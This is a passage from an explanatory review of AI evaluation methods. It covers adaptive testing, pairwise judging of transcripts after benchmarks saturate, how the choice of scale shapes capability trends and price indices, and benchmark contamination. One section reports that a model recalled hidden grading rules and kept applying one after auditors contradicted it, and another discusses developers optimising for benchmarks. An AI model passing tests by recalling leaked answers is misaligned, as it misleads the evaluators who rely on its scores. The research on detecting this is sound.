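Hofmann and colleagues tested saved copies of six models from successive stages of their training, called checkpoints, on six benchmarks. They used three measures:

- **Variance** is how much scores jump between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to the overall change during training. Lower is better.
- **Validity** is the average distance between the rank that one benchmark predicts for a model and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Lower is better.
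- **Saturation** is the rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score. A value near 1 means that scores keep rising as training continues.

The table compares the percentage score on randomly chosen items with Fluid Benchmarking.

| Items per benchmark | Variance, random → Fluid | Validity, random → Fluid | Saturation, random → Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 → 10.7 | 20.0 → 10.1 | 0.47 → 0.76 |
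| 100 | 19.8 → 6.1 | 16.9 → 8.7 | 0.64 → 0.85 |
| 500 | 10.2 → 4.9 | 9.1 → 8.3 | 0.79 → 0.88 |

With only 50 items, Fluid Benchmarking also did better on all three measures than the percentage score on the full benchmarks. Item response scoring produced most of the gain in validity, while the choice of items produced most of the reduction in variance. With 100 random items, switching from percentages to ability estimates improved validity from 16.9 to 10.6 but lowered variance only from 19.8 to 17.8.

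The method also avoids faulty questions, because a wrong answer key usually gives a question low discrimination. Random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets.

OLMo2-7B's results on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, illustrate how Fluid Benchmarking delays saturation. During the last 30% of training, the model's percentage score stayed between 81% and 82%, while its estimated ability kept rising. The model still failed nearly a fifth of the items. Fluid Benchmarking concentrated on items near the limit of the model's ability, whereas the percentage score also included hundreds that the model could already solve.

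### When no item is hard enough

An adaptive test can only use the items in its item bank. It couldn't separate Claude Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, for example, because both solve every challenge.

The difficulty estimates become unreliable even before models solve every item. Hofmann and colleagues note that every item the original 102 models all failed gets effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would soon reach those items, but the program couldn't rank them by difficulty. The team therefore recommends updating the estimates regularly with results from newer models.

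In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 secret medical exam questions, whose difficulties were estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. An adaptive test using 1.3% of the questions gave almost the same ability estimates as the full bank, with a correlation of 0.988. However, the amount of testing needed grows quickly for models above the bank's range.

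The question difficulties run only from −1.11 to 1.44, and most are close to 0. The test stops when the standard error falls to 0.3. With questions of average difficulty and a = 1, reaching that point takes about 45 questions for a model with an ability of 0 and about 630 for one with an ability of 4. A model with an ability of 6 would need about 4,500, more than the question bank contains.

Adaptive tests can separate models with the same percentage score, unless that score is perfect. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models with identical accuracy often had different estimated abilities, because the estimate depends on which items a model fails.

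### Predicting ability from correct answers

Two models that both solve an item may solve it differently. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge answers from eight nearly tied models on each of four old benchmarks. A knockout tournament produced rankings that agreed closely with those from GPT-5.5's comparisons of every pair (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00), with less than half as many calls to the judge. This shows that the tournament is an efficient substitute for comparing every pair, but not that GPT-5.5 prefers the more capable model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5.5's ranking from all pairs was negatively correlated with the models' scores (−0.57). Nearly tied scores are also a poor guide to the true order, so the experiment can't show which ranking is better.

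A study from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), checked such judgements against harder items. It simulated saturation with past models in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity:

1. The team grouped models by half-year. The main analysis predicted the abilities of eight models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, using the models of the preceding half-year as references.
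2. An item counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it.
3. The team sampled up to 100 saturated items per subject and kept only transcripts with correct answers, so that scores gave no clue to ability.
4. It measured each model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items with an item response model. This was the value to predict.

With scores alone, every model looks perfect, so the baseline predicts that each new model has the average ability of the reference models. The team compared this baseline with four ways of analyzing the transcripts. A program can count features such as length, expressions of doubt and tool calls. An embedding model can turn each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content. A judge model can rate transcripts one at a time from 1 to 10 (absolute scoring). In pairwise judging, the judge model compares two correct transcripts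 and picks the one that seems to come from the more capable model. The table gives the mean squared error of each prediction.

| Subject | Scores only | Transcript features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
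| All subjects | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of 5.3. It was the only method that clearly beat the baseline overall in the team's main statistical test, which accounts for each method's uncertainty. Within individual subjects, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

This is good evidence that correct answers contain information about ability, but the baseline assumes no progress between half-years, so a method can do much better than it just by detecting that the new models are stronger than the old ones. Ranking the new models against each other takes more precision. For the early-2026 models, the typical error in science was 0.5, about as large as the range of their overall science abilities (1.22 to 1.76). In coding, the typical error was smaller (0.33) and the range was wider (0.86 to 1.91).

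The gain also shrinks when saturation is more complete. The main definition of saturation allowed weaker models to fail some items. When the team kept only items that every reference and target model solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It was still 19% in coding but reached 118% in science, slightly worse than using scores alone.

### From a judge's preferences to an ability

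The team knew the reference models' abilities, so it used comparisons among them to work out how to convert a judge's preferences into an ability. Suppose each one-unit lead in ability adds 2 to the log-odds that the judge prefers the stronger model. If the judge prefers a new model to a reference model 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10, which puts the new model 1.10/2, or 0.55 units, ahead. The team repeated this for every reference model and benchmark, then averaged the results, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge's preferences tracked ability more closely.

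A judge can pick the stronger model for a poor reason. On one physics question, the judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to that of gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model, because GLM-5.2 included a derivation. The judge missed a mistake in the derivation. In absolute scoring, both answers got 6 out of 10. Such preferences predict ability only if stronger models tend to write more derivations.

### When a new kind of model arrives

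Style stopped predicting ability in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In maths, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underrated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three conventional models from the same half-year.

The conversion is most likely to fail for a new kind of model because it is based entirely on comparisons among older ones. If a one-unit lead raised the log-odds by only 0.5 for the new kind, the same 75% preference would mean a lead of 2.2 units instead of 0.55. Evaluators can't detect this change with the saturated items, since the models solve them all. They could detect it with harder items, but they use this method when they don't have any.

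Pairwise judging had difficulties besides reasoning models. It failed to beat the baseline in four of ten maths and science tests from early 2024 to early 2026: in maths in the first half of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in science in late 2024. In the latest failure, the reference models were reasoning models too.

Prediction error seems to depend more on how unfamiliar the predicted models are than on how much more capable they are. The error grew with the time between the reference models and the predicted models, whether the predicted models were newer or older, but not with how far new models surpassed the best reference model. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023.

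The method therefore needs recent reference models whose abilities have been measured on harder items. Once every item on a test is saturated, the test can't be used to measure the next group of reference models. A maintainer could use the judge's estimates instead, but the errors in those estimates would carry over into later predictions.

### Closed models and hidden reasoning

Developers of closed models often don't release the full reasoning, which contains much of the information. When the team removed reasoning from the transcripts, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the models' messages made no significant difference in any subject. Removing tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but didn't matter in coding.

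Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested with their reasoning hidden, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covered only coding, where tool use makes up about half of each transcript and gives the judge other work to compare. In science and maths, reasoning makes up more than 90% of the transcript, so an outside judge who couldn't see it would have little to compare. The developer could run the comparison itself or give an evaluator access to the reasoning. The judging cost only $55–105 for each half-year in the study.

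## Do rankings, gaps and growth rates survive a change of test?

People who favor different remedies for saturation disagree first about what has to stay the same when the test changes. A company choosing a model only needs to know which one is better. A government that wants to know whether AI progress is speeding up also needs to compare the sizes of the gaps between scores. A new test can keep the models in the same order but change those gaps, so the company gets the same answer as before and the government may get a different one.

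### What each claim requires

To rank model Z above model Y, an evaluator needs a test on which more capable models score higher. To conclude that Z leads Y by more than Y leads X, the evaluator also needs a constant unit, so that a point represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Claiming that progress has sped up means comparing gaps from different periods, so the unit must also stay constant as maintainers add and drop tests. Statisticians call a scale that supports only rankings ordinal, and one with a constant unit interval.

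The table uses invented scores for four models, released a year apart, on an easy benchmark and a hard one. The last three columns place the models on three ability scales.

| Model | Year | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 27% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 50% | 12% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 73% | 27% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Z | 4 | 88% | 50% | 3 | 7 | 1.75 |

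Three scales can rank models identically and still show progress as steady on the first, speeding up on the second and slowing down on the third. Scale 1 comes from the item response curve with discrimination a = 1 and item difficulties of 1 and 3, and ability on it rises by one unit a year. Scale 2 raises 2 to the power of the scale 1 value and then subtracts 1, so the yearly gains become 1, 2 and 4. Scale 3 compresses the top of scale 1, so the gains become 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

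All three scales can reproduce every score in the table if the item curves change to match the scale. On scale 1, the odds of success are e^(θ − b). On scale 2, they are (θ + 1)^1.44 / e^b, where b keeps its old value. Model Z, at 7 on scale 2, therefore still has an 88% chance of success on the easy benchmark. More scores would not help an evaluator choose between the scales, because all three scales predict the same result for any model on any benchmark.

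To pick scale 1, an evaluator has to assume a shape for the curves. On scale 2, a model needs 1 unit to go from 27% to 50% on the easy benchmark and 2 units to go from 50% to 73%. The logistic formula rules out such a curve because it allows only symmetrical ones.

The logistic curve fitted the scores of Ho and colleagues no better than a straight line with limits at 0% and 100%, so real data are little help in choosing between the two shapes. Going from 70% to 90% represents the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 70% on the straight line, but 1.6 times that gain on the logistic curve.

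Stretching a test's scale preserves rankings and some comparisons of gaps. If four models rank in the order W, X, Y, Z, the gap between W and Z is larger than the gap between X and Y on every scale, because the first gap includes the second. But a test with a different mix of skills can reverse rankings. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Different tests still mostly agree on the order, with a median rank correlation of 0.81 across pairs of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale.

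### The same history in capability units and in hours

Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their capability scale, C, into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted it to about 60% of the models in METR's data and kept the rest for checking. The R² was 0.85, so the conversion is good but not exact. Applied to four well-known models, it gives these horizons:

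| Model | Capability | Gain | Converted horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The three steps are about equal in capability units, but in minutes each is roughly three or four times the one before. Converting to minutes can also reverse which of two gaps is larger. Capability rose by 0.68 from GPT-4 to o1, nearly twice as much as from o1 to GPT-5, but in minutes the second gap is three times the first.

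The trend over time also depends on the measure, because linear growth in capability units is exponential growth in horizon. A steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. If the leading model had a horizon of one hour, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 7.6 hours, and the next, a year after that, would have one of 58 hours.

Many people felt that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues included older models, they estimated the first step at 0.6 units and the second at about 1.0. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Measured in hours, the second step is about 30 times the first, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have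 no good y-axis*.

### Does capability have a good vertical axis?

Lewis argues that no current measure puts AI capability on an interval scale, where equal differences in score reflect equal differences in capability. An evaluator has to infer the trait a test measures from the score, and then infer whatever people care about from that trait. A ranking is probably right if there is even a loose correlation at each step. Measuring the size of a gap requires a nearly lawlike relationship at both steps. For example, we wouldn't conclude that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who scores 4.

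Measuring capability in hours may not avoid the problem, even though hours have a true zero and a familiar unit. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, that single upgrade would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. He thinks horizons grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. On that view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability. The plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes is nearly as good a summary, with each extra 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon.

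Hours might still be the right unit for economic usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but the evidence so far is weak. Horizons grew from about one hour to five while the estimated effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from −20% to a heavily qualified +20%.

A more serious problem for growth rates is that benchmark designers build tests to separate the current leading models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose faster from about 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and designers released many new tests of maths, coding and reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the new tests gave reasoning more weight in the general scale, the new models would have gained extra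 points for being good at it.

METR's time horizons began to grow faster at about the same time, which could be independent confirmation or an effect of METR's mix of tasks. The easiest quarter of the tasks are single software actions, while most of the others are longer projects. Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the horizons of steadily improving models would rise slowly through the first group and faster through the second, and the trend would bend where the two groups meet. He calls his case far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

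Changes in the rate of progress on a fixed scale may still be informative. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the absolute slope of ECI means nothing, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The choice of unit scales the slopes before and after the change equally, so it doesn't affect their ratio.

This reply also works for some uneven stretches. If f is a smooth stretch and C(t) is the capability of the leading model at time t, the speed of progress on the stretched scale is f′(C) × C′(t). C is almost the same just before and just after a sudden change of pace, so f′(C) cancels from the ratio of the two speeds. A sudden doubling of pace is therefore a doubling on every smoothly stretched scale.

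However, evaluators have too few models to measure speed at a single moment, so they fit slopes to a year or more of releases. In that time f′(C) can change a great deal, as it does on scale 2. The reply also fails if the ruler has a kink at the level the models had reached, and Lewis suspects that both measures have one there.

### How strong is the evidence of an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues found a break in their own data in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. However, on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, their detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. It is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but provides only weak evidence that the pace changed.

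Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more thorough test using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, the team tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to early data, predicted the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. In some versions of the data, they filled in the days between releases so that frequent small releases would not look like faster progress.

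Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test could not establish a precise rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

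This is good evidence that a single straight line doesn't describe those three series. It is weaker evidence about capability in general, because the three measures concentrate on maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. Epoch AI also varied the shape of the trend while keeping one ability scale for each measure, so its test doesn't address Lewis's objection to the scales.

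### A price index that depends on the gaps

Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad alternative, because money already has a unit that people care about. But measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper means adjusting for improvements in the models, which again requires a capability scale. Zhu's price index shows how much the result can depend on the spacing of that scale.

The index combines 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu first estimates each model's capability, θ, from the log-odds of its scores, using an item response model for whole benchmarks. He fits ten anchor benchmarks, holds their difficulties and slopes fixed, and places the other 54 benchmarks against them. He then explains prices with a regression:

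log price = constant + β × θ + month effect + error

The coefficient β is the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effects trace how prices change for a model of constant capability. He re-estimates the regression in overlapping windows of 13 months, so that β can change as the market does. From one month to the next, the index moves by

change in average log price − β × change in average capability

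Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the whole period. By Zhu's main method, that gain was equivalent to a fall in log price of 0.58 a year, so the index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. An index that follows the price of each existing model fell by only 0.07, because developers mostly keep the prices of existing models unchanged and sell better models at similar prices.

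These figures come from the November 2026 revision. The first version reported a fall of 0.73, and an effect of 0.49 from dropping suspect benchmarks. Its data ran to August 2026, but Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived pages. The index dropped sharply in August, although the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. He concluded that the change of source had caused the drop, and ended the revised data in July.

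Zhu then checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models released in different years. Six of the nine he could test did not, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GPQA Diamond. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but the effect on the price index depended on how he treated the uncertainty in each model's capability.

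| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, six removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Treat estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the last row, the index falls by 32% a year instead of 59%. The average price is the same with either set of anchors, and the gain in average capability hardly changes, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the typical β drops from 1.00 to 0.48. The index moved because the distances between models changed unevenly. If removing the anchors had doubled every distance, β would have halved and the capability gain would have doubled, leaving the index unchanged.

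By the main method, the difference could be zero. That method draws capability values without using the prices, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price and therefore reduces the effect of changing the scale. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right. In all six cases, the central estimate shows prices falling faster than the simpler index's 0.07, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Two months account for half of the fall in the main index, which did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

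### Forecasts and thresholds that rest on rates

A forecaster has to decide which quantity to extend in a straight line, because the same scores can lead to different forecasts. In the invented example, repeating the last year's gain on scale 1 takes the next model to 4, or 73% on the hard benchmark, while repeating the last year's gain on scale 2 takes it to 11, or 64%.

The choice of scale can also affect how certain a forecast looks. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models' capability grows by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. After three years, the ends of that range are 0.66 units apart, but when both forecasts are converted to time horizons, the higher is about 11 times the lower.

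Policymakers can avoid some of this by defining thresholds as levels, such as outperforming a named reference model or solving most of a fixed set of dangerous tasks, because stretching the scale doesn't change whether a model meets them. It can change whether a threshold based on pace is met. Suppose a rule applies when progress in the latest year is at least twice the average of the previous two years. For the invented models, that ratio is 1 on scale 1, 2.7 on scale 2 and 0.3 on scale 3, so the rule applies only on scale 2.

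Anthropic used such a ratio in a safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It split the trend in its internal version of ECI at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend.

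Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than for earlier models. It attributed the faster pace to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. Basing the judgement on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size seems wise, given how much the ratio varied. Others drew stronger conclusions from the index. *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun.

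### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct check is to run the old and new versions of a test on the same models and plot the two sets of ability estimates against each other. Gaps and changes of pace carry over, apart from the choice of unit, if the points lie on a straight line, but only the ranking carries over if they lie on a curve. The models need to cover a wide range of ability, because almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch. They should also include the models that define the trend, because changing the test can change trends and gaps. METR's revised tasks shortened its estimated doubling time, and new tests helped to quadruple the open-weights gap on Artificial Analysis' index.

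Maintainers could also publish each trend under several reasonable choices of scale, as Zhu did with his two sets of anchors and three treatments of uncertainty. For ECI, this would mean refitting the index with other curve shapes, without suspect benchmarks, and with only the benchmarks that existed before each model came out. An acceleration that appeared in every version would be hard to attribute to the choice of scale. If it disappeared in one version, readers would know which assumption it depended on.

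Weaker models could help distinguish a distortion in the test's scale from a real change in the pace of progress. If the scale is distorted at a certain level, every developer's trend should bend when its models reach that level, whatever the date. If progress sped up across the industry in 2024, the trends should bend at about the same date but at different levels. Developers adopted reasoning methods at different times, so an evaluator would have to compare those that adopted them at about the same time.

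None of these checks can show that equal steps on a scale are equally important. Lewis compares this problem to early thermometry, when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave systematically different readings until scientists refined their instruments and theories together. Evaluators have no comparable theory of capability. For now, he recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, and answering them with specific evidence such as recorded incidents and insurance premiums.

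## Does a new test still measure the same ability?

If a maintainer replaces exam questions with tasks for AI agents, a model's score may rise just because the new tasks require something that model is unusually good at. Re-norming and linking both assume that this doesn't happen. In an item response model, each item has a single difficulty, b, which is the same for every AI model. If one item is harder than another for Gemini, it should also be harder for Claude, and still be harder next year.

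Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, treats it as necessary for comparing different populations.

### Items that are easier for some models

An item shows differential item functioning when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Suppose two developers' models all have an ability of 0, but an item has a difficulty of 0 for the first developer's models and 1 for the second's. With discrimination a = 1, the first group solves it 50% of the time and the second 27%. If the first group did better on the other items too, the gap might only reflect greater ability, so the evaluator has to compare models that match on those items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that researchers have largely ignored this problem in language models, although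 the same question may mean something different to models built in different ways.

Drift is a change in an item's difficulty over time. Suppose an item's difficulty falls from 1 in 2024 to −1 in 2026 because its topic has become common in training data. A model with an ability of 0 would solve it 27% of the time in 2024 and 73% in 2026. A maintainer who still used the old difficulty would conclude from the 73% that the model's ability had risen from 0 to 2.

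Evaluators rarely have enough models to check items one at a time. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the difficulty of a medium-difficulty item, with 95% confidence, takes about 120 answers from each group. A school test publisher can easily find 120 pupils, but few developers have released 120 models. An evaluator can instead get 120 answers per group by pooling four models' answers to 30 items that share a suspected fault. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes systematic checks of this kind across model families as "still nascent".

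### What a leaked anchor does to a link

Contamination makes a leaked item easier over time, but only for models whose training data included it. If the item is also an anchor used to link tests, the error spreads to scores for models and tests that the leak did not directly affect.

Suppose 20 anchor items all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination (a) of 1. Older models with an ability of 0 solve half of them, and newer models with an ability of 1 solve 73%. The newer models also score 27% on a new test, which puts its difficulty one unit above their ability, at 2.

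Suppose five of the anchors leaked and the newer models solve 95% of those. Their average on the 20 anchors rises to 79%, which corresponds to an ability of 1.3, so the maintainer overstates progress by 30%. The newer models still score 27% on the new test, so the maintainer sets its difficulty at 2.3 instead of 2. A later model with an ability of 2 that never saw the leaked items then solves half of the new test and gets a score of 2.3.

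Updating the difficulty of the leaked items shifts the error to models that haven't seen them. If the maintainer knew the newer models' true ability and estimated the difficulty from their answers, the five items would appear to have a difficulty of about −1.9. A clean model of the same ability solves only 73% of them, so on those items alone it would appear to have an ability of −0.9. The maintainer therefore has to find the leaked items and stop using them as anchors.

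### Evidence from rewritten and private tests

One way to find leaks is to compare public items with fresh counterparts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested two models on 89 coding tasks from the public DeepSWE benchmark and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. However, the changes may have made the tasks inherently harder, and the study could not measure by how much because it included no model known to be unexposed to the public tasks.

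The same study found more specific signs of a leak on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose grading tests are hidden from the models. While solving 63 of its tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden grading rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the instructions mentioned none. An earlier audit had found that K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule even after the auditors edited the task to contradict it. A model could guess some rules, such as vocal ranges, which are in music textbooks, but guessing is a poor explanation for the audit's finding. Recall of hidden rules may therefore account for part of K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the only test in Artificial Analysis' index that it leads.

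The strongest evidence concerns base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, along with their answers. Its output included 80% of the maths test GSM8K and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. Both tests are among the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used for their linked scale.

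When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because ERNIE might have solved many of those items anyway. On GSM8K, it cut ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard and none of the others had leaked, the leak raised its score by only about 5 points. The true effect could be larger, because the method counts an item as leaked only if a model reproduces it exactly, and so may have missed some leaked items.

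*CleanScore* (2026) describes a check that outsiders can run on closed models. It compares a model's accuracy on the public wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. To calibrate the method, researchers trained four models on the public wording of 100 items. A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that a developer used a particular dataset. A model that has memorised the answer, and not just the wording, could also do well on every version.

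Maintainers can make a cleaner comparison by writing public and private items together. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) present a reasoning test with 615 public and 205 private items. They kept all 820 private until they had tested the models, so those models could not have trained on the items, and the models' scores are a clean baseline. If a later model does much better on the public items than its private score predicts, a leak is a likely explanation. Each item took about 11 person-hours, so the private items alone took about 2,250.

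*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping the test set private addresses only one. Another kind arises during a test run, so a maintainer can't rule it out when releasing the benchmark. The exact number of kinds is uncertain, because two outside coders who applied this classification to published documents often disagreed.

### Does gaming distort the linked scale?

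Ho and colleagues checked whether developers had inflated their models' positions by optimising for particular benchmarks. They divided benchmarks released since 2024 into two sets: nine "optimised-for" benchmarks, on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score, and ten others. They then estimated each model's capability from each set, using every benchmark in turn as an anchor shared by both.

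Capabilities were on average only 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for set, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similarly large differences (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37), so the result may be due to chance. If developers had typically gained half a unit by optimising for the benchmarks they report, this check would probably have found it.

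The check could easily miss other kinds of inflation. If a leak raised every model's log-odds on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would estimate that the benchmark was easier and leave the capabilities unchanged. An average can also hide a few bad cases. If one model in ten had gained 1.2 units and the rest nothing, the average would still be 0.12. Developers may have trained on benchmarks whose scores they never published. Because the check left out benchmarks from before 2024, it provides no evidence about leaks in GSM8K or OpenBookQA.

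Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weights models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models, which would make the gap between the two kinds of model look smaller than it is. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this.

### Abilities that older models lack

Requiring new abilities can break the link between a new test and older ones, even when no items have leaked. A language model from 2022 without tools can't open a file or run a program, so it scores 0% on a test that requires repairing software. A somewhat better model of the same kind also scores 0%, so neither score can be used to link the test to older ones.

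Newer models also often lack scores on the old tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, separates four skills, including older-style question answering. Evaluators had not run the eight benchmarks that best define this skill on any model newer than mid-2024. The link between question answering and work as an agent therefore depends heavily on models from the years in between.

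Suppose those models have an ability of 2 in both skills, and a developer then releases a model with 2 for question answering and 4 for agent tasks. A linked scale gives the new model 4 if evaluators run only agent tests and 2 if they run only the old question-answering tests. The scale can't represent both results because it assumes the two skills rise together.

A missing input channel causes a similar problem. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini have no scores on the visual half of the AIQ comparison because they can't take images. Counting their missing answers as failures would treat a lack of image input as poor reasoning. But without visual scores, the two models provide no data for linking the visual subtests to the verbal ones.

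A successor with a similar name can also measure something different. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) links MMLU to MMLU-Pro, but treats the link only as a stress test of the method because both the content and the procedure changed.

### Models with different strengths

Even among models that can attempt every task, some benchmarks favour certain developers' models. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken. Gemini models, by contrast, did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified.

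Ho and colleagues consider this pattern weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern is also differential item functioning at the level of whole benchmarks. If a maintainer replaced GeoBench with another coding test, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models even if neither had changed.

The pattern may not last long enough for a maintainer to correct it with a constant. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used SWE-bench scores to predict 34 models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond:

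GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench should therefore score about 87% on GPQA. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the fitted line and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 below it, so two models with the same coding score could be about 12 points apart in science. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released after the line was fitted, scored 2.9 points above it. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's pattern has reversed, because it is only one model and the typical error was 8.2 points.

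### Uneven growth on the AIQ Benchmark

A single developer's models can also improve much faster on some skills than on others. The table shows accuracy on three of the AIQ subtests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave to Gemini models.

| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Missing parts of images |
|---|---|---|---|
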